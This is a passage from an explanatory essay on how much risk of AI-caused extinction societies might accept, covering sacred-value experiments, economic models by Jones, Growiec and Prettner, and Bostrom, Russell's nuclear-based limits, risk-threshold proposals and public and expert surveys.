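For AI, this suggests that a credible promise to share the benefits could increase public support more than a larger estimate of those benefits would. The promise also describes the choice accurately if the company is bound to keep it.

Elias and colleagues also asked half of the participants to rate the ethics of the system, including whether it exploited donors or violated human dignity, before they said whether they supported it. The other half skipped these questions. Support was similar in both groups, so raising the ethical issues did not alone turn people against payment. This may somewhat reassure a company that fears any open discussion of a sacred value will backfire, though these participants had no reason to suspect that anyone was trying to buy their consent.

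### When a better offer makes people angrier

In a political conflict, offering people a larger benefit can increase their opposition to a compromise. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Everyone opposed compromise on the issues they were asked about. 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and about 80% of the refugees were "moral absolutists", who rejected any compromise however much their people would gain.

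Each participant read one of three versions of an imagined peace deal. In the first version shown to settlers, Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank in return for peace with a Palestinian state. The second added $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years. In the third, without the money, Palestinians would also give up their claim to a right of return, which was sacred to them.

The money reduced opposition among settlers who were not absolutists, as an economist would expect, but it made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. The students split the same way when Israel offered to pay each Palestinian family $1,000 a year, and absolutist refugees also reacted badly to added benefits.

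Symbolic concessions by the other side had the opposite effect on absolutists. Among the students, they roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust. Among settlers, the odds of strong support for a violent response fell to about a quarter of what they had been. Participants did not think these concessions made the deals more likely to succeed, so expecting a better result does not fully explain their reaction. In a 2006 interview, the Hamas spokesman Ghazi Hamad similarly wanted Israel to apologise for 1948 before he would talk about negotiating the right of return.

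In one version, the added benefit was safety rather than money. Settlers would recognise the historic legitimacy of the Palestinian right of return and, in exchange, live free of the threat of war and terrorism. This promise also angered absolutists. People therefore don't always see a tradeoff as tragic, even when it offers protection from violent death. However, the basic deal already implied peace, so the extra promise may have sounded like a sales pitch.

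Elias and colleagues' participants judged a policy for other people, whereas Ginges and colleagues' participants considered an offer from an enemy or a foreign power in exchange for something of their own. AI risk resembles both cases. Voters might judge a limit on AI risk as public policy, but if a company offered them a share of its profits for accepting the danger, they might feel that it was trying to buy them off. It is also unclear what an AI company could offer as a symbolic concession. The concessions in the peace deals involved values sacred to the other side, and a company's lead over its rivals, though valuable to it, is not sacred in that way.

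### Changed answers and changed decisions

Participants' answers in these experiments did not decide any real peace deal or kidney transplant. The detail that researchers change also stands out more in a scenario than it would in real life. McGraw and colleagues told 863 adults about a drug company that was considering either setting prices by how much customers valued its products or offering lower prices to people on low incomes. Those who read about the first policy were more likely to say they would complain to friends or ask their doctor for a generic drug. The researchers did not check whether participants did either, and called for tests of whether people do what they say.

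Berman and Kupor tested a more realistic decision with 331 registered Democrats and Republicans. Participants chose how to divide a donation between groups supporting the two parties, and the researchers would pay out the raffle winners' donations. Giving the other party an extra $1 would bring their own party an extra $2. Only 35% accepted this exchange when they could avoid giving the other party anything, but 68% did when it would receive at least $2 either way. People's greater willingness to accept more harm when some was unavoidable thus extended to choices with real money, though only a few dollars were at stake.

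Elias and colleagues offered their participants an extra $1 if they let the researchers donate $1 to a foundation that wanted to expand payments to organ donors. Of those who had opposed payment at every number of transplants, 21% agreed, compared with 43% of the rest. Many opponents were therefore willing to give up money for their conviction. But most of the others also turned down the dollar, which suggests that some of their support was weak, unless they distrusted the foundation. The test also left out the possible gain in transplants, so it didn't measure whether a larger gain would change what people do.

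A few historical cases involved higher stakes. In *Unthinkable and Tragic*, Dolan (2013) examines General George Marshall's proposal to use chemical weapons and argues that a taboo on a weapon can stop constraining individuals when it conflicts with another norm. Policy changes in fields such as flood protection and nuclear power are a better test of whether a new description changes decisions, because governments had to act on them.

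### Which warnings about AI move people

In the closest experiment on AI, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) compared warnings to find out which would make Americans most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. In October 2025, 1,063 people each saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set.

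Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk ranked last of the six overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among 18–24-year-olds. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about nearby harms if they want the public to demand regulation.

The experiment measured which concerns people find most motivating, not which risks they would accept. None of the messages offered a benefit in return for a danger. Three respondents could all rank a message about extinction last for different reasons. One might think extinction is impossible, another might be terrified of it but see no point in signing a petition, and the third might accept a 1% chance of it in exchange for a cure for cancer. They would give the same answer but vote very differently on a proposed limit. The method also only ranks messages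 against each other, so a message can come last even if everyone finds it persuasive.

To measure acceptance, researchers would have to tell every participant the same risk, vary the benefit and who receives it, and ask whether the project should go ahead. Telling some participants that the company could wait a year without losing much would show how much approval depends on believing that the company has no safer option.

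## Calculations of how much AI risk would be worth accepting

Economists have openly weighed a chance that everyone dies against higher consumption, a calculation that a taboo would forbid. Depending on their assumptions, the risk of extinction they find worth accepting ranges from almost none to anything short of certainty. Engineers and regulators in other industries use far lower limits, and some researchers want similar limits for AI.

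### A model of growth against extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones set out the simplest version. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines that society can run an advanced AI for as long as it likes and then switch it off. The model uses these symbols:

- *T* is the number of years for which the AI runs.
- *g* is the yearly growth in consumption per person while it runs.
- *δ* is the chance per year that it kills everyone.
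- *c* is consumption per person, which starts at *c*₀.
- *u*(*c*) is utility, the wellbeing a person gets from a year of consuming *c*. Being dead counts as zero.
- *u′*(*c*) is the extra utility from one more unit of consumption.
- *N* is the number of people, and *ρ* is the rate at which society discounts the future.

After *T* years, consumption has grown to *c*₀ × exp(*gT*), and humanity has survived with probability exp(−*δT*). To keep things simple, Jones lets all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which consumption stays constant. Expected welfare is then

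exp(−*δT*) × (*N*/*ρ*) × *u*(*c*₀ × exp(*gT*)).

The term *N*/*ρ* multiplies everything, so it has no effect on the best choice of *T*. Running the AI for one more year costs each person *δ* × *u*(*c*), the chance of losing everything. It gains them *g* × *c* × *u′*(*c*), the value of being slightly richer. Society should continue until the two are equal, which happens when

*v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u′*(*c*)) = *g*/*δ*.

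Here *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States it is about 6, because valuing a life with 40 years left at $10 million works out to $250,000 a year, and average consumption in Jones's calculation is about $40,000.

As people get richer, another dollar matters less and another year of life is worth more dollars, so *v* rises. How fast it rises depends on the coefficient of risk aversion, *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. If we set today's consumption at 1 and today's *v* at 6, then *v*(*c*) = 6 + ln *c* when *γ* is 1 (logarithmic utility), and *v*(*c*) = 7*c* − 1 when *γ* is 2.

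Suppose AI brings 10% annual growth, about five times the American average of the past 150 years, and a 1% annual risk of extinction. The ratio *g*/*δ* is then 10, so society should run the AI until *v* has risen from 6 to 10.

| Risk aversion | Consumption when society stops | Years of AI use | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| *γ* = 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| *γ* = 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
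| *γ* = 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, society would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. With *γ* at 2, it would stop using AI after four and a half years, because utility then has a ceiling of 7 and the American average is already 6. Even infinite wealth would make a year of life only one-sixth better.

If the yearly risk is 2%, the ratio falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should never switch the AI on, whatever its risk aversion. The break-even risk is 10% divided by 6, or about 1.7% a year. A small change in the estimated risk can therefore change the answer from 40 years of AI use to none. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up".

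The acceptable risk also depends on how much a person consumes. With *γ* at 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a *v* of 2.5 and would accept a yearly risk of up to 4%, while someone who consumes twice the average has a *v* of 13 and would accept less than 0.8%. Anyone setting a single national or global limit would have to settle this disagreement between poor and rich.

### Why longer lives raise the accepted risk

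In Jones's second model, society decides once whether to adopt AI, and adopting it carries a one-time risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years.

With *γ* = 2 again, a year of life can be worth no more than 7. Mortality and discounting together reduce the value of future years by 2% a year, so unlimited wealth starting today would make each person's future worth 7 / 0.02 = 350. Under ordinary growth that future is worth 325, because people take time to become rich. Under 10% growth it is worth about 342. The most extinction risk worth accepting to move from ordinary growth to 10% growth is therefore 1 − 325/342, or 4.9%. Unlimited wealth starting today would justify a risk of only 7.1%.

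If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average, the future is discounted by only 1.5% a year and the value of adopting AI rises to about 458. The acceptable risk becomes 1 − 325/458, or 29%. For an even more cautious society, with *γ* at 3, the acceptable risk rises from 1.9% to 26.5%.

The ceiling on utility limits the value of extra wealth but not of extra years of life. Jones says that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", and Bostrom's comparison of AI to risky surgery relies on the same point. Presenting a risky release as a source of cures, and not just of profits, can therefore change how much risk is worth accepting as well as how the public reacts, provided that the cures depend on taking the risk. Some cures may be possible without it. In a 2025 talk, Jones suggested concentrating on narrow AI, for example in medical research,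 as one way to reduce the danger.

The model also assumes that medicine will never lengthen lives again without AI, which exaggerates AI's benefit. Because Jones holds the birth rate constant, a lower death rate also makes the population grow faster, and the welfare of the additional people counts too.

That last feature has a surprising consequence for people who care about distant generations. When Jones discounts the future less, the risk worth taking for unlimited wealth falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because there is more to lose. If AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because all those future people would live longer. The 91% comes from a discount rate so close to zero that the future with AI has almost infinite value, so it is better read as a warning about the formula than as advice. Jones himself finds it "unappealing" that, with logarithmic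 utility, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption, and he counts this in favour of assuming a higher *γ*. His choice of utility function thus depends partly on a prior judgement about which gambles are reasonable.

### What happens when the assumptions change

In the first model, the choice is between growth with AI and no growth at all. Houlden (2024) extends the model for effective altruists in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, letting consumption grow by 2% a year when the AI is off and spreading the risk over time. In one case with nearly logarithmic utility, the best period of AI use falls from 37 years to 15. In another, society should not use the AI at all.

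Houlden also tested a six-month pause for safety research, assuming 30% growth once the AI is running. A pause that cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.9% or 0.95% usually lowered welfare slightly, because it delayed the growth. The pause helped when people kept benefiting from extra wealth and either society cared enough about the future or the risk fell to 0.9%. Houlden later found an error in a related calculation of the best pause length, and correcting it made pausing the better choice in cases where it had not been.

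*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives a reason to expect a worse tradeoff than 10% growth for a 1% risk. Production is like a chain, and the tasks that AI can't do hold back growth until companies have automated nearly every task. But an attacker needs to break only one link, such as the financial system or a virology lab. The dangers may therefore arrive before most of the benefits. In the simple model, 5% growth would not justify starting if the yearly risk were 1%.

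Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a much more cautious result in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They calculate the one-off risk of extinction that society should accept for AI that raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. With a 3% discount rate and a risk aversion of 1.5, which they consider realistic, that risk is 0.28%. It rises to 45% with logarithmic utility and falls to about 1 in 87,000 with a risk aversion of 2.

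Much of this caution comes from how they value life. In their formula, a year of life is worth nothing at a consumption of one unit, which they describe as a subsistence level. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 units, which looks more like an amount in dollars than a multiple of subsistence. At a risk aversion of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with Jones's 6. Using Jones's figure in the same calculation raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%, so the 0.28% figure is weak evidence for a strict limit.

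Growiec and Prettner also criticize Jones, independently of that formula, for treating a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Jones reasons that each person faces the same danger either way, but he concedes that many people would disagree. Growiec and Prettner say those people might be right, because humanity can recover from individual deaths by having children but not from extinction. They also worry that the decision will fall to a few political leaders and chief executives who are unusually willing to gamble.

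A society could accept a large risk from AI and still be willing to spend a lot to reduce it. In the same 30% growth scenario, a society with logarithmic utility would accept a 45% risk if the only alternative were having no AI. But it would also give up 87.5% of its consumption every year to remove a 10% risk.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that AI is coming and asks how much the United States should spend to make it safer. In the best plan, the ratio of safety spending to consumption equals three numbers multiplied together:

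effectiveness of spending × extinction risk × value of remaining life.

For a cautious estimate, he assumes that spending 1% more would cut the risk by 0.01% of its size, that the risk is 1%, and that an average American's remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption. The product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%, so the country should spend about that share of its output.

The full model gives a larger figure. Jones assumes a 1% risk over ten years, half of which money could eliminate. Spending an entire year's GDP would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Even with safety work this expensive, the best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. The country would still be accepting a risk of about 0.67%, according to the model's formula.

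Since nobody knows the true inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations that drew them at random from wide ranges, with the risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. Spending at least 1% of GDP a year was worthwhile in 65% of them, and the average amount worth spending was 8.1% of GDP. These results leave out future generations, and when Jones added a future population the same size as today's, the 65% rose to 84%.

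In a third of the original simulations, however, the best amount to spend was nothing, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. If the baseline risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, for example, the best amount in the model would be zero. The 65% is a share of the combinations that Jones chose to consider, so it isn't the probability that such spending would be wise. He also had no data on how well safety spending works. In his 2025 talk, Jones called a smaller sum, $100 billion or about a third of 1% of GDP, "straightforward to justify".

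### Limits borrowed from other industries

Another approach starts from the risks that regulators and engineers already permit. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* catalogues such limits. For sudden, widespread collapse, it lists a yearly target of about 1 in 1.4 million for an ordinary American building and 1 in 10 million for a hospital. It also mentions the Citicorp Center, a skyscraper whose 1-in-16 yearly chance of collapse counted as unacceptable.

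The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed a limit for AI risk by comparing extinction with a nuclear meltdown. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), a press article, he takes 1 in 10 million per year as the acceptable chance of a meltdown. Because extinction is worse, he concludes that its acceptable chance must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He estimates that today's AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. He told NDTV that governments should set acceptable levels "for each type of consequence".

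Russell's starting point is stricter than most nuclear rules. The catalogue gives limits of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 a year for damage to a reactor's core. Only Russia and France set a limit of 1 in 10 million, and they apply it to a large release of radioactive material. If Russell had started from 1 in 100,000 and made the same reductions, he would have reached between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million.

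On the other hand, his step from meltdown to extinction is small. British rules on transporting dangerous substances treat a 1-in-a-million yearly chance of killing 1,000 people as acceptable. An extinction limit with the same expected number of deaths would be about 1 in 8 trillion per year. The comparison with other industries therefore supports a very low limit but doesn't determine how low it should be.

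Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley take a similar attitude but don't give a number. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* holds that "intolerable risks are absolute" and that no benefit could justify failing to make reasonable efforts to avoid them, which is how people talk about sacred values. But the paper allows risks to be weighed against benefits before they become intolerable, and it calls for regulators to give guidance on how to do this.

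The Berkeley researchers want wide safety margins to keep risk well below the intolerable level. For a model whose weights anyone can download, a developer might set the limit halfway to a human expert's ability, because the developer can't recall the model later. The researchers aim for "good, not perfect" thresholds. Most of their thresholds concern abilities, such as being substantially more useful than existing sources to someone planning a biological attack. Where their examples call for percentages, they write *x*% and leave others to fill in the figure.

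### Why the limits are so far apart

The periods differ, so the figures below are not exactly comparable, but the gap is far too large for that to explain it.

| Basis of the limit | Accepted chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Jones, logarithmic utility | 33% over 40 years |
| Jones, *γ* = 2 | 4% over 4.5 years |
| Jones, *γ* = 2, with mortality halved | 29%, once |
| Growiec and Prettner, risk aversion of 1.5 | 0.28%, once |
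| Russell | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion per year |

Even Jones's cautious society runs its AI at a risk of 1% a year, which is at least a million times Russell's limit.

The main reason is that the benefit in the growth models is enormous. At 10% growth, consumption doubles every seven years. Jones's formula can also be used to find how much growth would justify a given risk. With *v* at 6, a yearly risk of 1 in 100 million is worth taking for 0.000006% of extra growth, which is about a quarter of a cent on consumption of $40,000. Someone who insists on Russell's limit for a technology that really would bring 10% growth must believe that extinction is vastly worse than the sum of individual deaths, that there is a safer way to get the growth, or that trading this risk for growth isn't legitimate. One reason for the last view is that most of the people at risk have not agreed to the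 trade.

Regulators have seldom derived limits by weighing costs against benefits. Koessler and colleagues found that most appear to have copied limits from other industries or countries. Other regulators looked at the risks people already take, such as driving, or at the alternatives, as when American nuclear regulators compared nuclear power with coal. These methods produce low numbers partly because engineers in those industries know how to achieve them. An aircraft manufacturer can add a backup system, but Jones's imaginary society can only use the AI or leave it off. Jones acknowledges that waiting until the AI is safer might be better than either.

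The growth models estimate the most risk that would be worth taking if nobody could reduce it further, whereas industrial limits reflect what people have come to expect from a technology that engineers understand. A company that quoted Jones's 4% as its risk tolerance would be assuming that it had no safer option. If it adopted Russell's limit instead, it probably could not show that any powerful model met it.

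### Deciding with unreliable estimates

The main objection to all these numbers is that they are more precise than anyone's knowledge justifies. As Koessler and colleagues point out, there are few past incidents to learn from, researchers poorly understand why AI systems fail, and the relevant information is scattered. Companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about who might misuse them. A company that wants a low estimate can exploit this uncertainty. Even *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, which collects numerical limits, raises the concern that regulators might end up demanding "fake low probabilities backed up by clever experiments".

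False precision in risk estimates is a bigger problem for lenient limits than for strict ones. Suppose that credible estimates of the risk from some future system range from 0.1% to 20%. All of them far exceed a limit of 1 in 100 million, so nobody needs a better estimate to reject the system. But if the limit is 4.9%, whether the system is acceptable depends on which estimate is used.

Uncertainty about the risk doesn't automatically excuse a developer from deciding whether to accept it. In Jones's one-off model, only the average risk matters. If 0.1%, 1% and 20% are equally likely, the average is about 7%, which is too high for a society that would accept at most 4.9%. The 20% estimate contributes nearly all of that average, so a developer who dismisses it as alarmist has in effect decided that the risk is acceptable. The Berkeley researchers suggest a stricter test for measurements of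 how much a model helps an attacker. A developer could require even the top of the plausible range to fall below the threshold, and do more testing if it doesn't.

Koessler and colleagues don't want such estimates to decide releases, so they would use risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. A company or regulator would first set the highest acceptable risk, then map how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and finally identify the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit without further safeguards. When the company later decides whether to release a model, it would mostly test the model's abilities.

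In an invented example about biological weapons, the highest acceptable chance of a successful attack is 1 in 10,000 per year. Experts think that about 50 people a year would attempt one, and that each must complete five steps: having the idea, acquiring the agent, growing it, preparing it for use and releasing it. Without AI, an attacker has a 5% chance of completing each step, so the yearly chance of a successful attack is about 50 × 0.05⁵, or 1 in 64,000.

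If a model raises the chance of completing one step to 25%, the yearly risk becomes about 1 in 13,000, which is still within the limit. If it does so for two steps, the risk becomes about 1 in 2,600. The company should therefore set its capability threshold at substantial help with two steps and require stronger safeguards for any model that reaches it.

But if 150 people a year would attempt an attack rather than 50, substantial help with one step would be enough to exceed the limit. This is why Koessler and colleagues want the calculation to inform the capability threshold but not to fix it mechanically. They would also take expert judgement and ordinary safety engineering into account. They suggest asking different assessors to estimate each step, so that no one person can steer the total towards a convenient answer.

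Risk estimates could also directly inform a release decision without determining it. If an estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to tell its board or a regulator, or bring in outside evaluators for more tests. Koessler and colleagues would give the estimates more weight as estimates become more reliable, and urge companies to start practising making them now and to collect data on near misses.

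Their proposal addresses the objection about precision better than the one about incentives. A company that chooses its own limit, assumptions about attackers and capability threshold can still adjust any of them to permit the release it wants. Publishing all three would let outsiders see which one the company had changed.

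## Surveys and public reactions to stated risk levels

Neither Jones's growth models nor Russell's comparison with nuclear power involved asking the people who would bear the risk. Surveys could do that, but most ask how likely people think an AI catastrophe is. Very few, including one Australian survey, ask what chance of a catastrophe people would accept.

### Airline safety as a standard for AI

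*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) describes a University of Queensland survey in which 94% of 933 Australians expected AI systems to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation. The survey's technical report dates from November 2025 (University of Queensland, *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap*, 2026). Noetel doesn't quote the survey question. He treats the answers as a demand, though "expect" can also mean "predict".

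Noetel then compares this standard with the forecasts. A passenger's risk of dying on a commercial flight is 1 in 30 million, and about 150 people die this way each year. He writes that expert assessments put the risk from AI "at least 4,000 times higher".

The forecasts Noetel cites give a 2% to 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, whereas a flight lasts a few hours. Dividing 2% by 1 in 30 million gives 600,000, so the figure of 4,000 must come from a different comparison, apparently of yearly deaths. Multiplying 150 deaths a year by 4,000 gives 600,000, which fits Noetel's image of five Dreamliners crashing every day if each carries about 330 people. By 2100 that would add up to about 44 million expected deaths, the same total as a 2% chance of a catastrophe that kills about 2.2 billion people on average.

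The arithmetic behind the ratio of 4,000 between the risks from AI and flying is correct, but the ratio doesn't describe the danger to someone boarding a plane. Spread over 8 billion people, 600,000 deaths a year is an annual risk of 1 in 13,000 per person, about the same as taking 2,250 flights. The ratio is as high as 4,000 only because the average person flies about once every two years. For someone who flies ten times a year, the risk from AI would be about 225 times the risk from flying.

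The forecasts are a bigger weakness than the units. A comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* (2026) cites a large forecasting tournament in which the 5th percentile estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1 in a million and the 95th percentile was 37%, leaving out seven people who answered zero. If only extinction is counted, the low estimate works out to about 100 deaths a year, fewer than aviation causes, and the high one to about 250,000 times as many as aviation. Noetel's "at least" therefore holds for typical forecasters but not for all.

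### What people would accept in return

Respondents give up nothing by asking for airline-level safety, but Noetel also reports answers to questions with an explicit tradeoff. Half of the Australians would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.

The other half presumably accepted the exchange or were unsure. If everyone answered both questions, at least 44% of respondents wanted AI to be as safe as flying but did not reject a 1% chance of catastrophe, a far greater risk than flying. Many people's demand that AI be that safe may therefore be less absolute than it sounds, like the values that Baron and Leshner studied.

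Respondents agreed more about waiting, and 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. A majority would support even a 50-year delay. These answers are harder to interpret because they depend on what people thought they would lose by waiting. Someone who expects AI to cure cancer would be giving up far more than someone who expects better chatbots. In the discussion of an earlier Australian survey, *Australians are concerned about AI risks*, a member of the team said they did not know whether stressing the tradeoffs would have changed the answers.

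A better survey would offer each respondent the same hypothetical benefit and raise the risk in steps until they refused. Respondents would also need to know whether the benefit could arrive later without the risk, because a person who refuses a 1% risk today might accept it if AI were the only way to get the benefit.

### Surveys that measure fear

Other recent surveys provide little evidence about tolerance. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) polled people at a Harvard talk by Soares, who argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. They asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median estimate rose from about 50% to about 70%.

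The audience had chosen to attend the talk, so their estimates of the risk from AI can't be taken as the public's. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave 5% in answer to a similar question. The change in the audience's estimates is more informative than their level. After about an hour of talk and discussion, 60% of those who had known only a little about the subject raised their estimate, and none lowered it. If a government based an acceptable level of risk on what people currently believe about the danger, a persuasive speaker could change whether AI met it. Nobody asked the audience what probability they would accept, so we can't tell whether the talk changed that too.

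Experts have also mostly given forecasts rather than acceptable levels of risk. In February 2026, 59 leaders in AI safety and related fields gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%, according to *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*. Some of them didn't consider disempowerment a catastrophe if human values survived, so respondents who gave the same number may have had different outcomes in mind. For MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, researchers asked more than 270 experts to forecast how severe the harms from AI might be between 2025 and 2030.

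Voters' priorities don't reveal how much AI risk they would accept. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters, in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but only 6% ranked AI among their two most important issues. "Don't care" overstates this result, since a voter may be frightened of AI and still put rent and healthcare first, or may think that voting won't help.

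Poll questions about policy can imply a demand for zero risk. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published a survey of 2,000 American adults in *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025). In the survey, 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is "proven to be safe", a standard that no technology could meet if taken literally. 73% also supported slow, heavily regulated development, and about as many wanted regulation like that for pharmaceuticals, which regulators approve despite known side effects. Many respondents probably wanted strong evidence of safety and had no particular probability in mind.

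### Experts on who should set the limit

In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked experts to rate 98 statements about limits on AI. They published the results through Oxford's AI Governance Initiative in a white paper, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025). Of the 379 people they invited, mostly from a network that advises the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), 166 took part and 116 finished the survey.

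Companies have set most of the existing thresholds themselves, but participants generally agreed that several groups should share the task and that neither AI companies nor governments should do it alone. They worried about conflicts of interest and thought companies might underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold. In Noetel's survey of the Australian public, only 23% of respondents trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, and 74% were more worried that the government would regulate too little than too much.

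The experts wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify and governments could enforce. Schuett and colleagues also asked whether thresholds should be quantitative, but they don't list this among the qualities participants generally agreed on. An expert can therefore support strict, enforceable thresholds without wanting anyone to publish an acceptable probability of mass death.

Participants disagreed about how to justify a threshold. The options for risk thresholds included public preferences, expert opinion, limits from other industries and cost-benefit analysis. This disagreement matters because Jones's cost-benefit models and Russell's comparison with nuclear power give very different limits. Even if people agreed that a panel should choose the number, the panel would still have to resolve most of the disagreement.

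Participants also did not agree on how many tiers of thresholds to have, or on the role of computing power, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. Most thought a company should publicly announce that it had exceeded a threshold, but they disagreed about what else it should do. Some questioned whether thresholds were the right tool. The survey had no direct question about this, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that it may have implied that thresholds were desirable.

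### A 97% risk and a longer life

The publication of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) shows what happens when a well-known researcher states large numbers of this kind. Bostrom, who helped found the study of existential risk, considers when people alive today should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, and leaves future generations for another paper.

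The simplest version is a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, Bostrom assumes, people have 40 years left on average, roughly the difference between world life expectancy and the median age. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. A person would then live for about 1 / 0.0007, or 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when

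(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

This is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. To allow for changes in the quality of life, Bostrom uses a more general condition:

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀).

Here *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of life before and after. The break-even risks are:

| Remaining life if the launch succeeds | Same quality of life | Twice the quality of life |
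|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 99% |
| 60 years | 33% | 67% |

The second row is directly comparable to the Australian survey because both involve 20 extra years of life. By Bostrom's formula, those years alone are worth any risk of death up to 33%. Half of the Australian respondents refused a 1% risk in exchange for the same 20 years and a solution to climate change.

They may have refused because the exchange offended them, but it is at least as plausible that they cared about their grandchildren, disliked gambling with their lives, doubted that anyone could deliver the benefit, or expected it to come from ordinary medicine anyway. Each of these other reasons contradicts an assumption in Bostrom's simple model without involving a taboo.

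The same formula helps explain the support for delay. If success brings 1,400 years of life, launching now with a 5% risk gives an average of 1,330 years. Waiting ten years for a 0.5% risk gives about 1,090, because more than a fifth of people die before the launch. If success adds 20 years, the two options are nearly equal, at 57 years for launching now and 55 for waiting. If it adds none, waiting is better. People who support a delay may therefore expect less from AI than Bostrom does.

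### Waiting for safer AI

In Bostrom's later models, people can delay the launch while researchers make the system safer. Each year of delay lowers the chance that the launch kills everyone, but people also die of other causes during that year.

For example, suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current value each year. Waiting for the first year lowers the risk by 2.5 percentage points. But people with 40 years left have about a 2.5% chance of dying in that year, which reduces their 50% chance of success by 1.25 points. The gain is larger than the loss, so waiting is better. After about nine years the risk is 32%, and another year would gain only 1.6 points and lose 1.7, so that is the time to launch. Launching then gives a life expectancy of about 774 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch.

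The best wait depends on how quickly the risk falls:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 9 years | 32% |
| 20% | 7 years | 10% |
| 50% | 4 years | 3% |

In this kind of model, the acceptable level of risk isn't fixed but depends on how much safer another year of work would make the system. People with the same values would launch at a risk of 50% in one case and 3% in another. A company justifying its risk this way would have to publish an estimate of its safety progress as well as a limit.

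Bostrom then adds that a better life after the launch favours going sooner. Valuing distant years less usually favours a longer wait, though it can favour a shorter one if life would become much better after the launch. People also value the first extra decades more than the thousandth year, which makes them more cautious. Representing this with a figure from health economics lowers the simple break-even risk only from 97% to about 93%.

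Bostrom expects safety work to speed up once researchers have the actual system to study, with very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and slower progress after that. In many of his scenarios, it is therefore best to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full use. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In another version, repeated safety tests determine the launch date, so a system that keeps failing is launched later.

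If success adds 20 years of life, the break-even risk is 25% for someone with 60 years left and 80% for someone with five. Giving extra weight to the worst-off generally favours an earlier launch. But a medical breakthrough without superintelligence would favour waiting longer, perhaps 50 years, because most people would still be alive to benefit.

Bostrom does not recommend a policy. He warns that a badly designed pause could drive development underground, require oppressive enforcement or become permanent.

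### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

Russell and others have compared AI development to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks the better comparison is a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a risky operation, because a patient who declines surgery will die of the disease, whereas someone who declines Russian roulette is unharmed. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom argues that refusing AI won't save them.

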